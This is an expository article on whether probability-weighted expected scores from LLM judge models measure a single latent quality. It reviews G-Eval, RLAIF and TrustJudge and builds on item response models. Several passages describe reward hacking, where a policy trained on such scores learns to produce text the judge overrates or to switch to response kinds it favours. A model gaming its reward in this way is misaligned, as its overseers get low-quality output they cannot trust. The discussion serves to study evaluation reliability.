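# Do expected scores over language model rating tokens measure one latent quality?

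## What an expected score is and what it is assumed to measure

An expected score is the average of the grades a language model could give a text, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each grade. For example, developers might ask the model to grade a text from 1 to 5, then average all five grades this way instead of using only the grade the model writes. They use expected scores to compare AI systems, to pick the best of several candidate answers, and as the reward when they train another model. All of these uses assume that the score measures how good the text is, which calculating an average does not establish.

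The model that does the grading is a judge model: a language model that someone has prompted or trained to rate a response. Language models write one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. Before each token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. At the position where the rating belongs, a handful of those tokens stand for the categories of the rating scale, such as "1" to "5". These are the rating tokens. Spaces, punctuation and stray words usually get some probability too, so developers discard them and rescale the rest to sum to one. With K categories, and p_k for the rescaled probability of category k, the expected score is

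E = Σ k·p_k = 1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + … + K·p_K

Suppose a judge model rating response A gives the tokens "1" to "5" the probabilities 0.018, 0.072, 0.270, 0.405 and 0.135. These sum to 0.90, and the remaining 0.10 is on tokens that are not ratings. Dividing each probability by 0.90 gives the first row of the table below. The expected score is the sum of each rating multiplied by its rescaled probability, which is 0.02 + 0.16 + 0.90 + 1.80 + 0.75 = 3.63. Responses B and C are invented for comparison.

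| Response | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | p₅ | Most likely rating | Expected score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 4 | 3.63 | 0.90 |
| B | 0 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 4 | 4.18 | 0.73 |
| C | 0.3425 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6575 | 5 | 3.63 | 1.90 |

Two other common methods get a score from the same probabilities. One takes the most likely rating, which is 4 for both A and B and so hides the difference between them. The other samples a rating from the model's probabilities. For A, the sampled rating would be 4 in 45% of runs, 3 in 30%, and 1 in 2%. The average of many sampled ratings approaches the expected score slowly. For A, an average of 20 samples would typically differ from 3.63 by about 0.2. The expected score also loses information, since it is the same for A and C even though the judge model's ratings of C fall only at the two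 extremes.

There is a statistical argument for using the mean. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, point out that ordinary training treats rating tokens as unrelated labels, so if a human gave a 5, a prediction of 4 counts as no better than a prediction of 1. If the aim is to predict human ratings with the smallest squared error, the best prediction is the average of the ratings that humans would give. Zhang and colleagues prove that this average also achieves the highest possible Pearson correlation with those ratings. However, the argument applies to the judge model's average only to the extent that its probabilities match the spread of human ratings. Squared error also already treats the step from 1 to 2 as the same size as the step from 4 to 5.

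### From evaluation metric to training reward

*G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), an early version of the method, used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to grade summaries and dialogue replies on qualities such as coherence and fluency. Given the task and a criterion, the model generated a list of evaluation steps and then filled in a form with a rating. Plain ratings had two problems. One digit, often the 3 on a five-point scale, tended to dominate, so scores hardly varied. The models also wrote whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, which left many texts tied. Weighting each possible rating by its probability and summing the results addressed both problems. In the paper's example, a summary of a football story gets 2.59 for coherence.

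GPT-4's token probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu and colleagues estimated them by sampling 20 ratings for each text. *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (Siledar, Nath and colleagues, 2024) later applied the same formula to summaries of product reviews with about 100 samples, and noted that it then reduces to the average of the sampled ratings.

The gains in G-Eval were modest and not uniform. On a benchmark of news summaries, weighting raised the average Spearman correlation with human ratings from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4. But on another measure of correlation, Kendall's tau, weighting lowered GPT-4's result from 0.446 to 0.418. Liu and colleagues attribute this to ties, which they think inflate tau for the unweighted scores. Both statistics depend only on the order of the scores, so stretching one end of the scale would not change them. The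 comparison is therefore evidence that expected scores order texts somewhat better, but it doesn't test whether equal gaps in score are equal gaps in quality.

Using such a score in training demands more of it than using it for evaluation. In policy optimization, a form of reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) writes responses to many prompts, each response receives a number (the reward), and the training procedure repeatedly adjusts the policy to make high-reward responses more likely and low-reward ones less likely. Slight errors on some texts matter little when an evaluator grades a fixed set, but policy optimization shifts the texts towards whatever earns reward, including responses that the judge model overrates. Researchers call it reward hacking when the policy ends up producing highly rewarded text of low quality. The G-Eval team described a version of this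 risk in 2023, warning that a model trained on such scores might overfit to the evaluator's own criteria.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2024) used an expected score as a training reward. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model compares pairs of responses, developers train a separate reward model on the comparisons, and the reward model scores the policy's output. As training proceeds, the policy's responses drift away from those the reward model learned from, and its scores become less reliable. Direct RLAIF drops the reward model. Instead, a judge model rates each response from 1 to 10, where for summaries 1 means "awful" and 10 means perfect. The developers normalize the likelihoods of the ten ratings, compute the weighted score s = Σ i·P(i), and rescale it to run from −1 to 1. The linear rescaling that does this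 is (2s − 11)/9, so each one-point increase in s adds about 0.22 to the reward, whether it is from 2 to 3 or from 9 to 10.

Human annotators preferred summaries from direct RLAIF to those of the starting model 74% of the time, and dialogue replies 66% of the time. They also preferred its summaries 60% of the time to those of a policy trained through a separate reward model with a judge of the same size. Some of the advantage came from longer responses. When Lee and colleagues corrected for length, the 74% for summaries fell to 65% and the 60% fell to 56%.

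These results establish that the reward was useful. The judge was the smallest model in its family, and when a model of that size compared pairs of summaries, its choices matched human preferences only 62.7% of the time. Evidently, a fairly crude judge can still improve a policy. The experiment replaced the whole process from judge to reward at once, so it cannot show how much the averaging contributed, or whether ten equally spaced steps were better than some other spacing.

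The practice continues in 2026, in several variants. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on medical and scientific questions, with a reward that combines the expected scores of two judge models on a five-point scale. Each judge is weighted by 1/(1 + variance), so it counts for less when its probabilities are spread out. The weight would be 0.55 for response A in the table above and 0.22 for response C. On a medical benchmark, this reward alone scored 0.330, slightly below the best single judge at 0.339. Adding a rule that ignores responses on which the two judges strongly disagree raised the score to 0.364. When a provider does not reveal a judge's probabilities, the method uses the whole-number rating and sets the variance to zero, which gives that judge the same weight as a fully certain one.

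Other teams train the judge model itself to give accurate expected scores. Ji, Tan and colleagues (2026) did this for steps in computer-checked proofs in *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification*, using expert scores with decimals as targets. They avoided whole numbers because steps worth 3.6 and 4.4 would both round to 4, although a policy should learn to prefer the second. In *JoyInside-VLM-Agent*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese retailer JD.com compute an expected grade over the letters A to D when training a model that controls robots and smart devices. Letters have no numerical value, so the team assigned them 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Digits require the same choice, but it is easier to miss because "4" already looks like a value.

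### What kind of scale a rating is

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted measurements into types according to what their numbers mean. On a nominal scale, numbers only distinguish things, like the numbers on football shirts. On an ordinal scale, they also give an order, but the steps between them can be any size. Mineral hardness is an example, where a higher number means a harder mineral. On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers stand for equal differences in the thing measured, so warming from 10 to 15 degrees Celsius is the same change as warming from 20 to 25. Stevens's fourth type, the ratio scale, also has a true zero, which ratings are not assumed to have. A summary table in *S. S. Stevens Revisited* matches each type with a suitable average: the most common value for nominal scales, the median for ordinal scales, and the arithmetic mean only for interval scales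 and above.

The expected score is an arithmetic mean, so its ranking of two responses can depend on the spacing between the values assigned to the rating categories. The invented responses A and C tie at 3.63 when the categories count as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the top category is really far above the rest, with values of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, C scores higher, by 6.92 to 4.38. If the bottom category is far below the rest, with values of 1, 4, 5, 6 and 7, A scores higher, by 5.59 to 4.95. Only the spacing changes across the three cases, while the order of the categories and the probabilities stay the same.

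Some statisticians don't accept Stevens's types as rules about which calculations are allowed. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson complained that people kept applying them without answering criticisms as old as the typology. That is a fair objection to forbidding the mean, and E may turn out to be useful. But the objection does not settle what a half-point difference in E means, and a training procedure that responds to the size of such differences relies on an answer.

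An expected score is assumed to measure latent quality, written θ. "Latent" means that nobody observes it directly. A student's mathematical ability is latent, and examiners infer it from answers to questions. Statisticians developed item response models for such problems. These models give the probability of each rating as a function of latent quality and of properties of the question and the rater. Researchers who use expected scores often skip such a model and treat the score itself as the latent quality. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, treats the expected score as a solution's "latent strength".

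### Five premises behind the claim

The full claim is that E measures θ on an interval scale, meaning that a given difference in expected score corresponds to the same difference in quality anywhere on the scale and for any pair of responses. The claim depends on five premises.

1. The probabilities on the rating tokens express graded judgement about the response.
2. The categories are in order, so that a higher one indicates more quality.
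3. The steps between neighbouring categories are equal.
4. One quality lies behind the ratings.
5. The scale is the same for all responses.

These can fail separately, and each failure leaves a weaker claim standing.

The 45% that a judge model puts on "4" might reflect how often that digit follows similar prompts in its training data, and depend little on the response being rated. If the probabilities do not express graded judgement, E is still the average rating that the judge model would give over many samples, and it may predict human ratings well enough to be useful. Developers would have to check this for each new use, because they would not know why it works.

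Ratings may not be ordered by quality even when their probabilities carry information about the response. A judge model might give a 3 both to middling responses and to those it has no basis to assess, so a response rated 3 need not be better than one rated 2. Developers can then treat the ratings as labels and merge those whose order is doubtful. For instance, the total probability of a 4 or a 5 remains meaningful as long as responses in those two categories are better than the others.

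If only equal spacing fails, some rankings still hold. In the table, B has more probability than A at 3 or above (98% against 90%), at 4 or above (85% against 60%) and at 5 (35% against 15%), and at least as much at 2 or above. B therefore has the higher expected score under any values that keep the categories in order. The ranking of A and C has no such guarantee, and the size of the gap has no definite meaning for either pair.

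A prompt can easily violate the assumption of one quality by asking for a single rating of several. For dialogue, Lee and colleagues asked the judge model for one rating of "helpfulness and honesty", with 1 for a useless and dishonest response and 10 for a perfectly helpful and honest one. The prompt doesn't specify how to rate a helpful but dishonest response. The expected score is then an index that combines the two qualities, as a university ranking combines teaching and research, and their weights depend on the judge model. Optimizing an index can be sensible if the weights are stable and developers are happy with them. An index can also compare two responses that differ in only one of the qualities. Another option is to rate each quality separately, as Ji and colleagues do with three scores for logic, fit with the current state of the proof, and clarity.

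The last premise fails if a judge model gives different scores to equally good responses of different kinds, such as long and short ones. Comparisons within one kind can still be valid, which may be enough for a fixed set of texts because an evaluator can sort them by kind first. Policy optimization makes this harder because the policy can get a higher reward without improving quality, by switching to the kind of response that the judge model scores higher.

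## What the probabilities on the rating tokens represent

The first premise is that the probabilities on the rating tokens represent a graded judgement of the response. This sometimes looks plausible, as in an example from *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025). A judge model rates a blog post about Hawaii from 1 to 5 and puts 62% probability on "3", 38% on "4" and almost none on the rest. The post could be slightly better than a typical 3, and the expected score of 3.38 would then be a more precise grade than either whole number.

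A spread-out distribution can also reflect uncertainty about which category is right. Suppose a response recommends a dose of a drug, and the judge model cannot determine whether the dose is correct or dangerous. It might put 50% on "1" and 50% on "5". The expected score would then be 3, a rating that nobody who knew the facts would give.

A judge model may also assign more probability to certain ratings because those numbers are common in its training data, whatever the response contains. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, point out that "25 percent" appears about five million times in one large training dataset, compared with about one million for 24 or 26 percent.

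A judge model's expected score is 3 whether it puts all its probability on 3, splits it evenly between 1 and 5, or gives each of the five ratings 20%. These distributions should be handled differently. An even split between 1 and 5 is a reason to get more information, such as a pharmacist's opinion if the response recommends a drug dose. A uniform distribution may mean that the judge model has not assessed the response.

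Developers can look for evidence of each explanation. If the probabilities reflect number habits, the pattern should persist when the response changes. If they reflect uncertainty, they should shift towards one category when the judge model gets the relevant facts. If they reflect graded judgement, they should stay spread over neighbouring categories even when the judge model has all the facts. The Hawaii example fits graded judgement, but a judge model that was unsure whether the post deserved a 3 or a 4 would produce the same probabilities.

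### What the average keeps and what it loses

Wang, Song and colleagues defend the expected score with a theorem about entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution divides its probability. They prove that two distributions with different entropies can have the same most likely rating but different expected scores. Their proof puts all the probability on two scores. For example, if one response gets 90% on "4" and 10% on "5", and another gets 60% and 40%, the most likely rating is 4 for both, but the expected scores are 4.1 and 4.4. In general, if the less likely score has probability ε₁ for one response and ε₂ for the other, the expected scores differ by (ε₁ − ε₂) times the distance between the two scores, which is never zero when ε₁ and ε₂ differ.

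The theorem is correct, but it relies on the special case where all the probability is on two known scores, so the average determines the whole distribution. With three or more scores, different distributions can have the same average. The invented responses A and C show the opposite of the theorem, with different most likely ratings but the same expected score. A's distribution also has twice the entropy of C's (1.85 bits against 0.93), and the expected score loses that difference too. Which summary is better for real responses is therefore an empirical question.

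*TrustJudge* measures how often a judge model's separate ratings of two responses conflict with its choice when it compares them directly. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, whole-number ratings conflicted with the direct comparison in 23.3% of pairs. G-Eval-style probability weighting reduced this to 15.8%, and TrustJudge's own variant to 14.9%. Some of the reduction arises because a pair counts as a conflict when the ratings tie but the direct comparison has a winner. Breaking those ties at random would remove about half of these conflicts. The benefit also varied by subject. On mathematics questions, the conflict rate averaged over three smaller judge models was 19.41% with plain ratings and 19.55% with TrustJudge.

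### Better rankings and fewer ties

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the average rating with the most likely rating on pairs of responses with a known preference. Their four judge models included GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. A judge earned 1 point for picking the preferred response, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for picking the other one. The average did better in 92 of 120 comparisons. On the RewardBench benchmark, where the judges rated each response separately from 1 to 9 without written reasoning, using the average raised accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama.

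Almost all of this gain came from ties. GPT-4o's most likely ratings tied in 17% of pairs, and in those pairs the average picked the preferred response 72% of the time. Since a tie already earns half a point, breaking these ties adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 of the 4.0 percentage points. Llama's ratings tied in 35% of pairs, and the average was right in 69% of them, which accounts for 6.7 of the 7.1 points. Breaking ties at random would add nothing under this scoring, so the probabilities that a whole-number rating discards must contain some information about which response is better.

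The spread of the distribution may contain a little useful information that the expected score leaves out. Wang, Zhang and Choi also tried a risk-averse score, which subtracts from each average a measure of how far the distribution extends below it. This raised Llama's accuracy from 79.3% to 79.9% and GPT-4o's from 88.0% to 88.4%.

Developers often ask a judge model to write out its reasoning before it gives a rating. In these experiments, the reasoning made the distributions much narrower. GPT-4o's average standard deviation on RewardBench was about 0.8 points on the nine-point scale without reasoning and 0.3 with it. When judges rated responses separately on this benchmark, removing the reasoning raised the accuracy of the average rating by 6.5 percentage points across the four judges, and that of the most likely rating by 1.4. But reasoning usually helped when a judge had to name the better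 response without scoring either.

One explanation is that the rating depends on the argument the judge model has just written. If six out of ten runs produced an argument for a 4 and the other four an argument for a 2, the model could put almost all the probability on one rating at the end of each run, and the uncertainty would be visible only across runs. A narrow distribution after written reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the judge model would reach the same rating again.

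Ties are common partly because judge models rate most responses highly. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 judge models rate responses to 5,000 prompts, sampling ten ratings for each response. On a ten-point scale, preferred responses nearly always got high ratings, often above 8, and two of the larger judges gave rejected responses average ratings between 7 and 8. Repeated ratings of the same response also varied. The most consistent judges gave a response their most frequent rating 70–80% of the time, and some others did so only 40–50% of the time.

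A finer scale produced fewer ties but more errors. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B rated the response that GPT-4 preferred higher in 50.1% of pairs, equal in 42.5% and lower in 7.4%. On a ten-point scale, the figures were 61.2%, 27.1% and 11.7%. Most of the pairs that were no longer tied matched GPT-4's preference. In average accuracy, probability-weighted scores matched the ten-point ratings or beat them by up to five percentage points, even though Girrbach and colleagues broke the ties between ratings at random.

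They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict quality from a model's internal activations at the position of the rating. For Qwen3 14B, the probes recovered useful information about quality where the weighted scores did poorly. The probabilities on the rating tokens can therefore poorly reflect information that is present inside the judge model.

### Expected scores for long agent tasks

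In July 2026, Kwok and colleagues applied the method to AI agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools. Their judge model, usually Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the records of two attempts at the same task and rates each on a 20-step scale. The final score averages the expected scores over several criteria and repeated evaluations.

In one example, an agent had to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. In the successful attempt, the agent ran the original query for five minutes and compared the two outputs directly. In the failed attempt, it gave up on running the original query on the actual database and compared the new query's output with the original's output on a modified copy. The judge model identified this problem in its written reasoning but often described the difference between the attempts as slight. Kwok and colleagues repeated the evaluation 100 times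 with each scoring method. The last column counts half of the ties as correct, as a coin toss would on average.

| Scoring method | Right | Tied | Wrong | Right on average after a coin toss for ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely rating, 5 points | 12 | 88 | 0 | 56 |
| Expected score, 5 points | 69 | 0 | 31 | 69 |
| Expected score, 20 points | 77 | 0 | 23 | 77 |

In 100 runs, the discrete judge was right 12 times and tied the two attempts 88 times. If those 12 runs stayed right under the five-point expected score, that score was right in 57 of the 88 tied runs and wrong in 31, which is better than a coin toss. The 20-point scale was right in eight more runs, a gain small enough to be chance. All 100 runs compare the same two attempts, so they show how consistently the judge model orders this pair but give little evidence of its accuracy on others.

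Any tiny difference in the probabilities will break a tie, including one caused by formatting, so an absence of ties is not in itself evidence of better judgement. Kwok and colleagues report a second comparison, using GPT-5.5. Its provider does not reveal token probabilities, so they gave its written reasoning to Gemini 2.5 Flash and used Gemini's probabilities to compute an expected score. With one evaluation per pair, this score put the successful attempt first in 80.1% of pairs. GPT-5.5's own whole-number ratings did so in 74.9% and tied in 10.9%. But this measure counts every tie as a failure, and breaking ties at random would get half of them right on average, raising GPT-5.5's result to 80.35%. The same correction also puts the whole-number ratings slightly ahead when the researchers average 2, 4, 8 or 16 evaluations, so the expected score did no better here than random tie-breaking.

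The results for robots are more favourable. On 500 pairs of videos, expected scores identified the robot that made more progress 87.4% of the time, compared with 70.8% for discrete ratings from the same model. Random tie-breaking could explain that gap only if about a third of the discrete ratings had tied.

The scores are also useful for choosing among several attempts. On Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of tasks in a computer's command line, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 83.1% of single attempts. Choosing the highest-scoring of five attempts raised this to 86.5%, where a perfect choice would have given 92.1%. To make the choice, Kwok and colleagues rescale the expected scores to run from 0 to 1 and convert the difference between two of them into a probability that the first attempt is better:

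P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)))

Even if one attempt scores 1 and the other 0, this probability is only 73%. Multiplying the scores by ten first would raise it to almost 100%. The rating tokens don't determine the right multiplier, so these probabilities depend on a convention for scaling the scores.

Kwok and colleagues also claim that the score tracks an agent's progress through a task. On Terminal-Bench, the Spearman correlation between step order and score was 0.848 for successful attempts and 0.769 for failed ones, so the score tended to rise even when the agent was heading for failure. They call the score a "calibrated estimator of task progress", but a rank correlation cannot establish calibration. A score that rose steadily from 0.1 to 0.2 over nine steps and then jumped to 0.9 at the tenth would have a perfect rank correlation.

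They also used expected scores as rewards in two reinforcement learning experiments. The first trained a policy to control a simulated robot, where the ordinary reward depends only on whether the task succeeds. Adding the judge model's estimate of progress at each step let the policy reach the same success rates in about 55% of the steps. By default, this estimate was added only for successful attempts. The final success rate was 76%, against 69% without the added reward. The second experiment trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems. For each problem, the judge model compared the reasoning in 16 answers, and the result counted toward the reward with a weight of 0.1. With this addition, Qwen3-8B needed about 10% fewer training steps to reach a given accuracy. Neither experiment included a policy trained on the judge model's whole-number ratings, so they don't show how much of the benefit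 came from using expected scores.

### Distortions on the way to a score

Token probabilities can also mislead when some of the probability falls outside the rating tokens, and formulas handle this differently. Girrbach and colleagues' formula multiplies each rating by its raw probability without rescaling. For response A, which had 10% outside the rating tokens, this produces 3.27 instead of 3.63. A response could then score lower because the judge model was more likely to begin its answer with a word. Licht and colleagues avoid this by rescaling the rating probabilities to sum to 1. If their total was very small before rescaling, however, the score describes how the judge model would rate the response in the rare cases when it begins with a rating.

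The normalization formula printed in *TrustJudge* applies the exponential function to the probabilities themselves, which makes them much more equal. On a five-point scale, the expected score would be 3.51 if a judge model put all its probability on 5, and 2.49 if it put it all on 1. The accompanying text describes converting the probabilities to logits first, which would give ordinary rescaled probabilities, so the software may not have this problem.

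Many providers reveal only the 20 most likely tokens at each position. When Licht and colleagues used GPT-4o with a nine-point scale, at least one rating token was missing from the list for typically more than 90% of texts. A missing token is at most as likely as the last one on the list, so omitting it usually has little effect on the average. Missing tokens matter more when the judge model is nearly certain about two responses, because their scores may differ only in the probabilities that the provider leaves out. The limit also excludes more ratings on finer scales. Wang, Song and colleagues collected the top 20 tokens while using a scale of up to 100 points. With 100 points, at least 80 ratings have no reported probability at any one position.

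Numbers with more than one digit cause another problem, since some models write "10" as two tokens, "1" and "0". On a ten-point scale, the probability of "1" as the first token is then the combined probability of the ratings 1 and 10. If a judge model has a 30% chance of writing "10" and a program reads this as a 1, the expected score falls by 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 points. To get the probability of "10", the program can multiply the probability of "1" by the probability that "0" follows it. Licht and colleagues avoid the problem by using a scale from 1 to 9, and Kwok and colleagues by using letters.

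Number habits are harder to remove. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, measure them by asking a judge model for a random number within the rating scale. A model without habits would give every number the same probability. In their tests, Llama and Prometheus favoured the highest number, Gemma both ends of the scale, and Qwen and Mistral tended to favour 1. If hₖ is the probability of rating k in these random-number prompts, their correction amounts to

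corrected pₖ ∝ pₖ / hₖ^λ

where λ sets the strength of the correction and the results are rescaled to sum to one. Suppose that the random-number probabilities for ratings 1 to 5 are 0.10, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.20. With λ = 1, response A's expected score falls from 3.63 to 3.33, and its most likely rating changes from 4 to 3.

The correction helped on some tasks. When Asato and colleagues included the task's instructions in the random-number prompts, the average Spearman correlation with human scores rose from 0.344 to 0.380 for summaries and from 0.619 to 0.715 for sentence similarity. Most of the gain on sentence similarity came from Llama, which improved from 0.07 to 0.47. For the helpfulness of responses, the average rose only from 0.130 to 0.138. Four of the five judge models gave most of those responses a 3 on a scale from 0 to 4 but rarely chose 3 as a random number, so the correction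 made 3 even more likely. A model may therefore favor a number when it rates responses but not when it picks random numbers.

Some habits would leave the ranking of responses unchanged. If a judge model ignored the response in 20% of runs, whatever the response, and drew its rating from the same distribution in all of those runs, every expected score would move a fifth of the way towards the same number. The relative sizes of the gaps between scores would also stay the same. Habits that multiply the probabilities, as the correction assumes, can change both the ranking and the relative gaps.

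### Judges trained on their rating probabilities

Instead of interpreting whatever probabilities a judge model happens to produce, developers can train it to produce useful ones. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) does this with pairs in which people preferred one response, the chosen one, over the other. The method treats the two ratings as independent random draws and computes the probability that the chosen response gets the higher one:

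P(chosen beats rejected) = Σₖ pₖ(chosen) × P(rejected gets a rating below k)

Training raises this probability. For the invented responses A and B, B gets the higher rating in 51% of draws, A in 17%, and they tie in the other 32%. The measure can also separate responses with equal expected scores. A and C have the same expected score, but C gets the higher rating in 56% of draws and A in 34%.

The formula uses only the order of the categories, so training does not determine how far apart they are. Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer X to Y, and that neither response appears in any other pair. The model best satisfies the training objective when X beats Y in 60% of draws and loses the rest. It can do this by putting all of X's probability on "3" and splitting Y's, with 60% on "1" and 40% on "5". It can also replace the "1" and "5" with "2" and "4". The expected scores differ by 0.4 in the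 first solution and 0.2 in the second, but both fit the preferences equally well. The same is true if the model puts all of Y's probability on "3" and splits X's, with 60% above "3" and 40% below.

This makes the spread harder to interpret. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* treats a wide distribution as a sign of uncertainty and says one with several peaks can capture disagreement among annotators. In the example, people disagree, but their preferences do not determine whether X or Y should have two peaks. A real dataset constrains the model further because the model has to fit many responses at once.

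An optional step in the method uses labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to push a response's probability into the matching region of the scale. This gives the regions a meaning that pairwise preferences cannot provide. The step had little effect on ranking, raising the 32-billion-parameter version's average accuracy on three benchmarks from 68.5% to 68.9%. The labels also do not determine the distances between or within the regions.

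Expected Value Alignment, which Ji and colleagues used for steps in mathematical proofs, trains the average score directly towards experts' decimal grades. Different distributions can match the same grade. For example, a judge model can reach 3.6 with 40% on "3" and 60% on "4", or with 35% on "1" and 65% on "5". The spacing of the scores comes from the experts. If their step from 3 to 4 covers a larger improvement in quality than their step from 4 to 5, a perfectly trained judge model will reproduce that uneven spacing.

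### Good order, uncertain distances

Most of the evidence for averaging, like the G-Eval correlations, depends only on the order of the scores. In an exception, Kwok and colleagues replaced a robotics judge's discrete scores with the average of eight expected scores, and the mean distance from human ratings fell from 1.11 to 0.72. The new scores are closer to the numbers that people assign, but the experiment does not show that those numbers are equally spaced in quality.

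Licht and colleagues found that two models can rank items about equally well but differ widely in how close their scores are to a reference scale. They had models score political advertisements for negativity and compared the results with a scale based on people's choices between pairs of advertisements. The Spearman correlations were 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-72B and 0.89 for Llama-3.3-70B, but Llama's typical error was more than twice as large, at 0.29 against 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama put so much probability on a few numbers that averaging barely smoothed its scores.

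The ranking results support treating expected scores as ordinal measurements that are often, but not always, better than whole-number ratings. They don't test the interval claim that equal differences in expected score reflect equal differences in quality. Testing this would require a way to place responses on a scale of quality without assuming that the ratings are equally spaced.

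## How item response models link ratings to one latent quality

Item response models can place responses on a scale of latent quality, θ, without assuming that the ratings are equally spaced. A formula gives the probability of each rating at each value of θ, and fitting the model finds the values that best explain the observed ratings. The models come from educational testing, where several markers may grade the same essays and some are stricter than others.

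### A noisy impression cut into bands

Early item response models mostly dealt with answers that were either right or wrong. Samejima (1969), in *Estimation of Latent Ability Using a Response Pattern of Graded Scores*, wanted to use partly right answers as well. In one of her examples, 883 pupils in the suburbs of Tokyo had to discover the rule behind a classification of simple figures and apply it to 18 more. She put the 392 pupils who got all 18 right in the top category, the 67 with one mistake in the next, the 20 with two mistakes in the one below, and the other 404 in the lowest. Her graded response model gives the probability that a pupil of any given ability falls in each category.

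Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, derive the same model for judge models. Suppose that a judge forms an impression Z of a response before rating it:

Z = θ + error

The error is zero on average and follows a logistic distribution, which looks much like a normal one. A parameter α, the discrimination, controls its size, with a larger α meaning a smaller error. The judge divides the range of possible impressions into K bands at the cut points β₂ < β₃ < … < β_K, and gives the rating k when Z falls between β_k and β_{k+1}. It therefore gives k or higher whenever the error exceeds β_k − θ. With a logistic error, the probability of that is

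P(rating ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β_k)))

and the probability of exactly k is P(rating ≥ k) − P(rating ≥ k + 1). Each β_k is a cumulative threshold, the latent quality at which a rating of k or higher becomes as likely as not.

For example, with thresholds of −2, −1, 1 and 2 and a discrimination of 2, a response with θ = 1 gets at least a 2 with probability 0.998, at least a 3 with probability 0.982, at least a 4 with probability 0.500, and a 5 with probability 0.119. Every response gets at least a 1, so subtracting each probability from the one before it, starting from 1, gives probabilities of 0.002, 0.016, 0.482, 0.381 and 0.119 for ratings 1 to 5.

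The formula can be useful even if nothing inside a language model resembles an impression, as long as the ratings follow it. Whether they do depends partly on the assumption that the discrimination, α, is the same at every threshold. Samejima justified this assumption for problems that take the same kind of reasoning from start to finish, and left problems with several different stages for later work. A judge model might separate 1s from 2s by whether the response answers the question at all, and 4s from 5s by its style. It could easily be better at one of these distinctions than the other.

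The thresholds must also be in order. If β₄ were below β₃, the subtraction would give the rating 3 a negative probability.

### Comparing neighbouring categories

Masters (1982), in *A Rasch Model for Partial Credit Scoring*, built a different model for ordered categories. His partial credit model compares each category only with the one below it:

log(P_k / P_{k−1}) = θ − τ_k

The adjacent-category threshold τ_k is the quality at which ratings k − 1 and k are equally likely. One unit above it, k is e (about 2.7) times as likely as k − 1. These ratios determine all the probabilities. For example, suppose that the thresholds τ_2 to τ_5 are −2, −1, 1 and 2, the quality θ is 1, and rating 1 has a weight of 1. Rating 2 is e³ times as likely as rating 1, because θ is three units above τ_2, so its weight is 20.1. Rating 3 is e² times as likely as rating 2, so its weight is 148.4. Rating 4 has the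 same weight as rating 3, because θ equals the threshold between them, and rating 5 has a weight of 54.6. Dividing each weight by the total of 372.5 gives probabilities of 0.003, 0.054, 0.398, 0.398 and 0.147.

These thresholds have a different meaning from Samejima's, even when their values are similar. In this example, a 4 becomes more likely than a 3 at θ = 1, but a rating of 4 or higher becomes more likely than not at about θ = 0.87. Unlike cumulative thresholds, adjacent-category thresholds can also come out in the wrong order. Verhelst and Verstralen argue in *Some Considerations on the Partial Credit Model* that the model does not justify interpreting each τ as the difficulty of a step from one rating to the next.

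In *A Generalized Partial Credit Model*, Muraki added a slope, a, so that the right-hand side becomes a(θ − τ_k). With a higher slope, ratings change more sharply with quality.

The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989, allows for differences between raters. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives it in its original setting, where people answer questions and raters mark the answers:

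log(P_k / P_{k−1}) = θ − δ − λ − τ_k

Here δ is the difficulty of the question and λ is the severity of the rater. If one rater marks two answers to the same question, everything except θ cancels from the difference in the answers' log-odds. A strict rater and a lenient one should therefore find the same gap between the two answers. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies the model to ratings of hate speech, describes this invariance as the main reason for using it. In the Rasch tradition, if the ratings do not fit the model, researchers should look for a problem with the raters, the questions or the concept rather than change the model.

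*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that the basic model assumes all raters are equally consistent and all questions discriminate equally well. Neither assumption is likely to hold for a panel of large and small judge models.

### Examinees, questions and markers

When a judge model rates responses, the response takes the place of the examinee, because its quality is the unknown. The judge model is the marker, and the criterion or prompt is the question, or item. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) notes that researchers have usually treated language models as the examinees and benchmark questions as the items. Its own method instead treats documents as examinees and rubric criteria as items.

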